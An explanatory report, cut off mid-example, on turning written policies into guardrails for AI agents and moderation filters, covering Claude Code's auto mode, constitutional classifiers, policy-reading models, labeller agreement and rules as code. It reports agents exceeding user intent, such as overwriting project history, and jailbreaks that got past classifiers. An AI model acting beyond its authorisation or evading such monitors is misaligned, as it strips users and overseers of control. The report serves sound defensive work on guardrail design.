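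Compared with a permissive enclosure that requests approval for every action it can't guarantee to be safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a public set of command-line tasks. However, the agent completed fewer tasks with Flowsh, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on the command-line tasks.

The labels can also be wrong. A language model can paraphrase what it reads, and the text can influence a later decision even if the model copies none of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well two systems trace such influence in 400 scenarios. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, a label-based system called FIDES scored 0.522. The paper's own system scored 0.928, but it analyses records after the event and doesn't block actions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations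 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of three test suites, one each for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of these, the code needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. A language model wrote the medical policy, so the 74% is only a rough guide to what real companies would find.

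The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it would also block compensation for many customers who plainly ask for money in other words. The shop's pressure clause has the same problem, and access to more records wouldn't solve it.

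When agents had the policy only in their instructions, they broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, with the highest rate on medical tasks designed to provoke violations. The checks were certain to reduce this to zero because the same checks counted the violations. The more informative result is that the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because a blocked agent received an error message explaining the problem and could try again.

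Far more test suites leave the policy unstated. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 test suites and found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word, so a builder could not yet write rules from them.

### A combined guardrail in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project. The model judges the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, then reconsiders at length only the actions it flagged.

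The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second pass cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A structured rule could avoid this error by accepting only approval of the exact action, as the *LEANGUARD* system does for customer-service agents. But users would then get more approval requests, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such requests and pay less attention as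 the requests accumulate.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the model-judged mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic had earlier advised users not to replace careful human review with the mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

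## Three ways to turn a written policy into a filter

Claude Code's fixed rules settle the easy actions, and a language model judges the rest. A company usually has a written policy for cases that need judgement, and it can turn that policy into a filter in three ways. People can label examples according to the policy, and engineers can train a classifier on the labels. A language model can instead write the training examples, which saves most of the labelling. Or a language model can read the policy each time it judges a case. The shop could use any of these methods to enforce its ban on messages that pressure distressed customers. The choice affects how many labels the shop needs, how much each verdict costs and how soon an edit to the policy takes effect.

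### Labels from people

OpenAI builds the classifiers in its Moderation API, a service that screens text for other companies, from thousands of examples labeled by hand under a fixed policy. Such a classifier runs quickly and takes little compute. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading models it was releasing, and suggests training one for complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how many labels a classifier needs to gain the advantage.

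The shop would struggle to collect that many. Suppose it wants 20,000 labelled messages, a quarter of them violations. If one message in 200 is a violation, staff would have to read about a million randomly chosen messages to find 5,000. At a minute each, that is nine or ten years of work for one person. Searching only among complaints would be quicker but would miss violations that nobody complained about. The labels also help only if staff mostly agree on them.

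### Examples written by a model

Anthropic avoided most of this labelling in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wanted to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical weapons and similar things. Real violations of such a policy are rare, but the policy itself is fairly easy to write down. The method has four steps:

1. Staff write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content that are forbidden and the kinds that are allowed. The allowed kinds help to mark the boundary, because an ordinary chemistry question can look a lot like a dangerous one.
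2. A language model writes questions and answers of each kind, then translates and rephrases them to cover more languages and styles. The label of each example follows from the kind of content the researchers requested.
3. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers.
4. While Claude writes an answer, the output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If it crosses the cut-off, the system stops the answer there.

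A policy-reading model would be far too slow for the last step because it would have to reason about the constitution after every token. Artificial Analysis points out that an output check may have to hold back text before the user sees it, but a classifier that scores every token lets the user read the text as it is generated.

On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The researchers estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both figures were the lowest of any system in the comparison. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic figures relayed in *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate* (Blockchain.News, 2026). Anthropic's *Next generation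 constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a public contest found one jailbreak that worked across many questions.

Learning was therefore useful even though a written policy already existed. Training turned the policy into a classifier fast enough to run on every token, much as the ACAS Xu network replaced a table too large for the aircraft. But unlike that table, a constitution is incomplete. Where its wording leaves a case open, the classifier learns the interpretation reflected in the model-written examples. If the shop asked a model for messages that pressure distressed customers and got 10,000 variations on "this offer ends tonight", the classifier would learn to recognise deadlines. The shop would still need real messages with human verdicts to discover this, but a few hundred violations for testing would be enough, rather than thousands for training.

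#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that changes the classifiers' input and how often the ones that need more compute run. The first version's output classifier evaluated Claude's answer without the question, while the new exchange classifier evaluates both together. The shop's classifier would likewise need the customer's earlier messages.

The new system also works in two stages. The first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second, which requires more compute. The first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while processing the conversation, so it adds very little work.

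*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refused 0.05% of requests in its first week on real traffic, and that it used a fortieth of the computation of a single exchange classifier that reads everything. Neither figure is directly comparable with the first version's, because the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model on a sample of conversations and the 23.7% was relative to the main model's computation. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the four systems that Anthropic compared, and the two-stage system with the probe held up best.

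### A model that reads the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Both read a policy and reason about a case before giving a verdict. OpenAI tested them by supplying several policies at once, and counted a result as correct only if the model's verdict matched the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Correct on every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
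|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are right, with recall R, the share of violations that the guardrail catches:

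F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The scores for several policies at once look poor partly because a model must judge every policy correctly to get credit. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that judged single policies correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy per policy.

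The table also shows that policy-reading models benefit from learning. OpenAI further trained gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, to apply supplied policies. The resulting model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3%, up from 32.5% and higher than the much more capable gpt-5-thinking. For Safety Reasoner, OpenAI rewarded the model when its verdicts matched those of human experts. This method therefore also uses labels, but they teach a general skill of applying policies, which a shop can get by downloading the model without labelling anything itself.

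#### What the reading costs

Reasoning about every case takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of its total compute in some launches. But trained classifiers don't always use less. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's compute, or 19% of the combined total. The size of the guardrail and the share of traffic it checks affect compute as much as whether it reads a policy.

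OpenAI reduces the amount of content Safety Reasoner has to review by running small, fast classifiers first. In biology and self-harm, for example, classifiers with a low miss rate pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some cases OpenAI also sends the answer while Safety Reasoner is still reviewing it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

Suppose the shop puts a small classifier in front of a policy-reading model. The classifier catches 98% of violations and also passes on 10% of permitted messages. Of 100,000 daily messages, 500 of them violations, the reader gets 490 violations and 9,950 permitted messages, about a tenth of the traffic. If the reader misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted messages, the results are:

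| | Violations | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reader | 490 | 9,950 |
| Stopped | 441 | 199 |

About 69% of the blocks are now correct, compared with 18% when a filter with the reader's error rates judged every message alone. This figure is optimistic, because permitted messages that the classifier wrongly flags are probably harder for the reader to judge too. The reader also can't catch the ten violations that the small classifier let through, so the classifier's cut-off has to be set to allow more false alarms.

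### Long policies

Real policies often have dozens of rules, and some rules make exceptions to others. In *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.5 was much worse at identifying exactly which rules were broken when the rules depended on one another, and worse still when the policy also used invented concepts. But the average policy also grew from 16 rules to 29 and then 33.

Length may explain much of the first drop, because GPT-5.5 had more rules to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues' overall disagreement rates imply that it misjudged about 4% of the rules whether or not they were independent. With invented concepts, its error rate rose to between 6% and 9%, so the unfamiliar concepts themselves probably caused errors.

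Smaller models' scores fell more sharply. The exact-match score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell from 38.6% with independent rules to 2.0% with dependent ones and 0.2% with invented concepts. When the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the related exceptions and conditions, its score rose to 42.3% on dependent rules and 8.0% on invented concepts. To do the same, the shop would have to ask nearly 30 questions per message instead of one, and somebody would have to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule.

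Many mistakes came from reacting to keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a forbidden statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied. Models also applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed context that ruled the exception out. More reasoning helped with dependent rules and invented concepts, but barely helped with independent rules. A shop with a short policy of independent rules would therefore gain little from paying for long reasoning.

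The benchmark is artificial in ways that matter for a filter. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and the average conversation breaks five to seven rules, whereas only one in 200 of the shop's messages breaks the shop's clause. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, and the results don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

### Policies that change

A policy-reading model should change its verdict when the policy changes. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SingGuard* with 2,000 examples in which a policy edit either changed the correct verdict or left it unchanged. Their model, also called SingGuard, comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and judges both text and images. They trained it on roughly three million samples, including many in which the same content is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another.

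| Content under the edited policy | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model | SingGuard, reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| Still forbidden | 52.4% correct | 75.8% correct |
| Still allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Newly allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Newly forbidden | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Training helped most when a new policy rule forbade something, but SingGuard still let through 43% of the newly forbidden content. It was no better than the general model at allowing content once the rule against it was removed. If the shop banned a fixed sales phrase by adding a sentence to the policy, it could not assume that the filter would catch the phrase, so it should write a rule that matches it directly.

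SingGuard can answer in three ways, which makes it a useful measure of what reasoning costs. In fast mode it gives a verdict and the broken rule immediately. In slow mode it works through the policy rule by rule. In hybrid mode it first computes

confidence = p(chosen verdict) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

and reasons further only if the result is below a cut-off.

| Mode | Accuracy on changed policies | Seconds per case |
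|---|---|---|
| Fast | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 73.8% | 0.67 |
| Slow | 74.2% | 7.28 |

Hybrid mode had most of slow mode's advantage and took less than a tenth of the time. Slow mode's full advantage was only about two percentage points, so an organization might reasonably do without it.

### Verdicts that contradict their reasons

One advantage of a policy-reading model is that staff can read its reasons, but these are less useful if the verdict doesn't follow from them. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails whose reasoning identifies a request as harmful but which then answer "safe", and others that block a request after giving reasons to allow it.

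Their remedy also uses generated examples. A large model receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes an explanation. A judge then scores the explanation on whether it applies the policy properly and whether the verdict follows from it. The researchers train a smaller model on the explanations that score well. During training, they also adjust the smaller model's internal activity to keep the parts involved in reasoning linked to the parts involved in the verdict.

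With a seven-billion-parameter model, average F1 on harmful prompts rose from 69.9% to 81.6%, and consistency rose from 8.0 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale. Most of the F1 gain came from the generated explanations, since a version without the internal adjustment reached 81.1%.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rival training method scored higher for consistency (9.65, compared with 9.36 in the same test) but had a slightly lower F1 (80.7%). A model can consistently apply a wrong interpretation of the policy. The consistency scores also come from a language model, which may make mistakes. The tests used standard sets of harmful content instead of policies that changed.

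The shop can prevent the most obvious contradictions with ordinary code. It could ask the model only for a list of the rules a message breaks, and have a program block the message whenever the list isn't empty. The model could then no longer name a broken rule and let the message through, but it could still describe a violation in its reasons and leave that rule off the list.

### Specialised guardrails on unfamiliar input

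Guardrails trained for one kind of input can fail badly on another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared their small model, UniGuard, with DynaGuard, which applies policies written by users, and PolicyGuard, which detects policy violations. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy with each case, while ATBench contains long records of what agents did.

| Guardrail | F1 on PolicyGuardBench | F1 on DynaBench | F1 on ATBench |
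|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 87.6% | 72.0% | 7.1% |
| DynaGuard | 59.3% | 75.5% | 60.5% |
| UniGuard | 64.8% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 76.9% | 66.5% |

PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each did best on the benchmark their own developers published. PolicyGuard even beat GPT-5.2 on its benchmark, but it missed almost everything in the agents' records. A small specialised model can be an excellent choice for a shop whose traffic resembles the training data, but the shop can't establish that resemblance from a score on somebody else's benchmark.

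UniGuard needed only 1,000 cases, taken from public data sets. A language model rewrote each one in other forms, such as a long conversation or a record of an agent's actions. Training on these raised F1 by 18 points on DynaBench and by more than 55 on each of the other two. But UniGuard started from an existing guardrail that could already recognize harm, so the cases only had to teach it to handle new forms of input.

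An F1 score in the sixties is weak evidence that a guardrail can tell violations from acceptable cases, unless the reader knows what share of the test cases are violations. If half are, a guardrail that blocks everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%.

UniGuard's clearer advantage is that its stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. The two differed by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, compared with 8 to 45 for PolicyGuard and 19 to 46 for DynaGuard. This matters to anyone who sends only uncertain cases to a person or a larger model, because an overconfident guardrail doesn't pass its mistakes on.

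### Labels, traffic and the pace of change

A team with only a few hundred labels does better to have a model read the policy. OpenAI recommends this when developers lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk, when the harm is new or changing, and when slow classification is acceptable. With tens of thousands of good labels, a trained classifier may be more accurate. Nobody has measured a threshold between those points, and UniGuard's 1,000 cases show that the better choice depends heavily on the starting model.

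Traffic matters because a classifier's cost comes mostly before use, while a policy-reading model's cost recurs with every message. Let V be the number of messages per day, D the number of days between policy changes, c_read and c_class the costs of one verdict from each, and R the cost of relabelling and retraining. The classifier is cheaper when

V × D × (c_read − c_class) > R

SingGuard's times allow a rough cost estimate, with its fast mode standing in for a trained classifier and its slow and hybrid modes for two policy-reading models. In this example, a machine costs $2 an hour and judges one case at a time. After each policy change, staff paid $30 an hour relabel 5,000 examples at a minute each, which costs $2,500. If a model writes the new examples and staff check only 500 of them, the cost is $250. These prices are invented and exclude the computing needed for training and for generating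 examples.

| Messages per day | Policy-reading model | Policy must last this long to justify relabelling | Policy must last this long to justify generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Slow | 22 months | 2 months |
| 100,000 | Slow | 1 week | Less than a day |
| 100,000 | Hybrid | 6 months | 19 days |

At 1,000 messages a day, the shop has little reason to pay people for new labels, because it will probably revise the policy before the savings cover the cost. At 100,000 messages a day, a classifier quickly recovers its cost if the alternative is reasoning at length about every message, but most of that saving disappears if the alternative is the hybrid reader.

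Generated examples suit a busy service whose policy changes every few weeks, and they are the natural choice for checking every token. These recommendations consider only cost, so a team that finds one method clearly more accurate on its own messages might reasonably pay more for it.

Reading the policy also takes less compute when a guardrail reuses work the main model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure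 agreement with another model, which may be wrong.

At that rate, 100,000 harmless conversations would produce 1,000 false flags. The assessment also comes after the response, so the method is better for choosing conversations to review than for blocking them. The shop could ask its own agent a similar question, but that check would not be independent of the model. An agent that failed to detect a customer's distress when writing a message may also fail to detect it when assessing that message.

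## Vague policy wording and what labelled examples settle

Before the shop can measure whether a filter catches pressure on distressed customers, somebody has to decide which messages count as pressure. Where the policy clause leaves a case open, the verdict depends on a choice between readings. A common argument for learning is that a classifier can handle vague words that no programmer can turn into code. A classifier does return a verdict on every message, but training it may only hide who chose the reading.

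### Open texture

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this open texture and argues that every general rule has it at some point, even if the rule works smoothly in ordinary cases.

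A longer definition doesn't remove the problem, because people who write a rule can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. A town that bans cars to keep its park quiet hasn't weighed quiet against children playing with toy cars. An official has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives. Hart warns against defining words rigidly to avoid such choices, because that settles future cases "in the dark".

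Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts that Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further and insisted that a rule's wording alone never determines the outcome. A builder doesn't have to settle that debate. Even the refund clause leaves unclear whether a $600 voucher is a refund. But one or two such decisions will settle almost every refund case, while new doubts about what counts as "distressed" or "pressures" will keep arising.

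A policy can fail to give a verdict in three ways:

- A word is vague. A customer who writes about a death in the family is distressed, but it is unclear whether one who complains in capitals about a late parcel is.
- A clause is missing. The policy protects distressed customers and doesn't mention a customer's grieving sister who is dealing with the order.
- Two clauses conflict. Suppose another rule requires the agent to warn customers before their right to return goods expires. A warning to a bereaved customer may be both compulsory and forbidden.

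A definition can narrow a vague word, an extra sentence can fill a gap, and an order of priority can resolve a conflict. If staff only mark the message "block", the label doesn't record which of these problems they faced, if any. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation for images with text, experts first marked each case as decidable or underdetermined under the rules. The shop could give its staff a similar option.

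### How far readers agree

If a clause settles a message, two careful readers should reach the same verdict. The share of messages on which they agree is a poor test of this when violations are rare. Suppose two employees read the same 10,000 messages and each flags 50 as pressure, but only 25 of those are the same messages:

| | Second employee flags | Second employee allows |
|---|---|---|
| First employee flags | 25 | 25 |
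| First employee allows | 25 | 9,925 |

They agree on 9,950 messages, or 99.5%. Yet when one of them flags a message, the other agrees only half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach if each flagged 50 messages at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would flag a given message with probability 0.005 × 0.005 and both would allow it with probability 0.995 × 0.995, so they would agree with probability 0.99005. Kappa is therefore (0.995 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005), or about 0.5. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two labellers.

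Real labels show the same gap. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. Kappa was 0.50 on the study's main three-way classification of hate speech.

Detailed guidelines can greatly raise agreement. In an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 among people who used their own judgement, 0.15 among those with a short definition, and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. The short definition didn't help, which suggests that a one-line policy clause may not either. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that hate speech is too subjective for written rules. It doesn't show that the guidelines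 drew the line in the right place, because people can apply a bad rule consistently.

Agreement also depends on which cases people read. Two annotators in *SalamahBench* (2026) agreed on the harmfulness of 94.4% of 500 Arabic prompts, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa was only 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used prompts that a strong guardrail had misclassified. Three senior reviewers who rated proposed policy rules for *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also agreed less in categories that depend on intent and context, as the pressure clause does.

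### What a score against disputed labels means

Suppose the shop trains a classifier that reproduces the first employee's labels perfectly. Measured against the second employee's labels, it is 99.5% accurate, but it misses half of the violations and half of its blocks are wrong. We can't tell from these figures whether the classifier or the second employee is mistaken.

Imperfect labels limit a filter's score even when every message has a right answer. If two labellers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A perfect filter would score only 90% against either one's labels. A filter that scored 95% would have to reproduce some of that labeller's mistakes.

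In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found about this much disagreement among five language models they used as labellers. Pairs of models gave conflicting verdicts on 10–20% of chatbot answers about drugs and weapons.

A majority vote removes some random mistakes, but it is less useful when people disagree for a reason. Oesterling and colleagues looked for such reasons in a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. For each person, they derived simple rules that predicted that person's "unsafe" labels from features such as "the model changes the subject". They compared these with rules derived from safety experts' labels.

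Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even though the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing openly, a case the policy didn't settle. College-educated raters judged an answer that suggested tea for a cough to be unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less accepted it.

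Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, and a more precise policy can specify whether changing the subject is enough. Where people's values differ, somebody has to decide whose view counts, and a majority vote makes that decision without anyone noticing. The derived rules are approximations. In tests on language models, rules of this kind predicted 71–83% of verdicts, so they may not reflect a person's actual reasons.

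### Labels as precedents

Hart compares two ways of teaching a boy how to behave in church. His father can tell him that every man must take off his hat, or can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. The boy who watches has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. A guardrail trained on labelled messages learns in the second way. Wang and colleagues observe in their work on ConsisGuard that most moderation data sets contain texts and labels but no reasons based on the policy.

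*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses labels openly as precedents. In the paper's tests, it stored 40,000 labelled cases and retrieved the 16 closest to each new text. A retrieved case counts as a vote for its label only if its similarity to the new text reaches a threshold set for that case. The text gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case is similar enough. The system uses each case's current label, so an operator can change its verdicts by relabelling cases, without retraining a model.

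Such a system can settle messages close to its precedents and pass on those that are far from all of them. But two messages can have similar wording and differ in what matters, as Yang's look-alike actions did. Suppose staff block the message "This price ends tonight, so decide now" to a bereaved customer, and the agent then proposes to tell the same customer, "Your right to return the coat ends tonight." The label on the first message doesn't show whether staff objected to any mention of a deadline, which would make the new message wrong too, or to pushing a sale, which would make the new message a kindness.

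The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists when two cases count as "the same" among the main philosophical problems of precedent. Judges make this easier to answer by publishing their reasons. The shop could ask staff to add a sentence explaining each disputed label, though Oesterling and colleagues caution that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

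### Rewriting the policy until readers agree

Disagreement can also help to improve the policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a loop:

1. Policy experts label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the verdicts differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguous wording and clarify it.
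4. They repeat the test until they are satisfied with the policy.

OpenAI said that this reduced the time for a policy change from months to hours. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reports OpenAI's finding that the technique was less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones. Each decision is written into a document that a manager can read. The loop still needs labels, but only enough to test the wording. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) likewise says that checking whether a model applies a policy as intended often relies on human labels or expert judgement.

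In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote a policy and had a language model reword it. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same texts under each version. People read only the texts whose labels differed, and revised the policy. They repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

The procedure compares one tool's verdicts under two wordings, although the researchers describe the 0.9 threshold as a level of agreement among people. Two employees with different ideas of pressure could still disagree about a policy that passes. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require inferring an author's intentions, and they acknowledge that highly subjective categories may not reach the threshold. The policy-reading model they trained on the resulting labels had an F1 of 91% on hate speech but 73% on harassment, which is probably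 the closest of their categories to the pressure clause. They don't know whether the data or the difficulty of the subject caused the lower score.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude and had five language models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

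To find better wording, the researchers had one model apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or according to their purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all the readings agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. Another model then rewrote the five rules that caused the most disagreement. Three of them changed as follows:

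| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 → 0.033 |

A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it breaks the original rule. It clearly satisfies the revised rule, which requires less. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

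The shop could likewise get almost perfect agreement by banning any mention of a deadline to a bereaved customer, but this rule would also block the reminder about returning the coat.

The researchers also left the rules unchanged and told all five models which method of interpretation to use. This usually reduced disagreement, but how much depended on the rule. Hart had argued that methods of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they are also general rules whose words need interpreting.

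### Judgement or habit

People who favour learning can argue that a classifier captures judgement that no rule can state. The soybean and lecturer experiments support this, since people's decisions were a better guide than their explanations. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests eight language models and moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, where the same word can express pride or contempt. It argues that definitions supplied at run time can't provide the contextual judgement needed to tell which is meant.

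The opposing view is that a classifier turns annotators' unexamined habits into a policy that nobody approved. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined two public data sets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one data set and 14.4% in the other.

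These figures show that labels can depart from a plausible policy without anyone noticing. They don't show that anyone broke instructions, because the labellers hadn't worked from those 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. Models trained on such labels to score answers went against the principles nearly as often, in 21–23% and 13–18% of cases. Buyl and colleagues object that annotators can set "precedents" at will, without the review that judges face. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) criticises policy-reading models on related grounds, arguing that moderation also needs deliberation and appeals.

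Whether a classifier can learn the pressure clause depends largely on whether staff already share a judgement about how to apply it. If experienced employees independently block the same messages but can't say why, they share a judgement that a classifier may be able to learn. The person responsible for the policy should still read a sample of the labels, because staff can agree out of habit. A sales team, for example, might unanimously accept countdown timers simply because it has always used them.

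Two employees could start by labelling the same few hundred messages, including many suspicious ones, as "block", "allow" or "the clause doesn't settle this". If they disagree about reminders of the right to return goods, a manager can settle the question by adding a sentence to the policy. If they disagree about how many reminders amount to pressure, the manager can choose a number or record a few decided cases with reasons. The classifier can then learn from messages that staff agree on but the written policy still doesn't explain. Messages they still disagree about should go to a person, because a confident score from the classifier would only reflect whose labels were more common in its training data.

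## Trials of turning legislation into program code

A benefits office must apply the law as published, to everyone, from the day the law takes effect. The shop's manager can rewrite the policy when staff disagree about what counts as pressure, but a benefits office cannot rewrite the law.

Legislation is the strongest case for writing a check by hand. The rules are already written down, so an office avoids much of the difficulty of getting them from experts, and the law takes precedence over officials' past decisions. If officials have misapplied an income limit for years, a classifier trained on their decisions would learn the mistake.

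Rules as code is the practice of publishing or encoding legislation as programs that a computer can run. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Government Hub, March 2025), from researchers at Georgetown University, uses an OECD definition under which the code is an official version of the rules. *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (Perron and Logie, 2024) treats the code as closer to guidance, to be read alongside the law. If the code is only guidance, the law prevails when the two conflict.

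Researchers encoded the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. Governments took up the idea of turning legislation into code more recently, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several official programmes. New Zealand began one in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales encoded a gaming regulation and built a compliance tool on the code.

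Encoding legislation is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. At that rate, one person would need three or four years to encode the French tax code, which runs to about 3,500 pages and changes often. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do the encoding.

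### A benefit rule and its exception

Catala is a programming language for tax and benefit law, which the French public finance administration has used for parts of its tax code. Its designers wanted lawyers and programmers to write the code together, so its syntax follows the way statutes state a general rule and then make exceptions. Take an invented provision: "From 1 January 2026, a household with a monthly income below $1,500 is entitled to the heating benefit, unless a member owns a second home." Without the lines that define each quantity, it could look like this in Catala:

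```
scope HeatingBenefit under condition current_date >= |2026-01-01|:

  label general
  rule entitled under condition monthly_income < $1,500
  consequence fulfilled

  exception general
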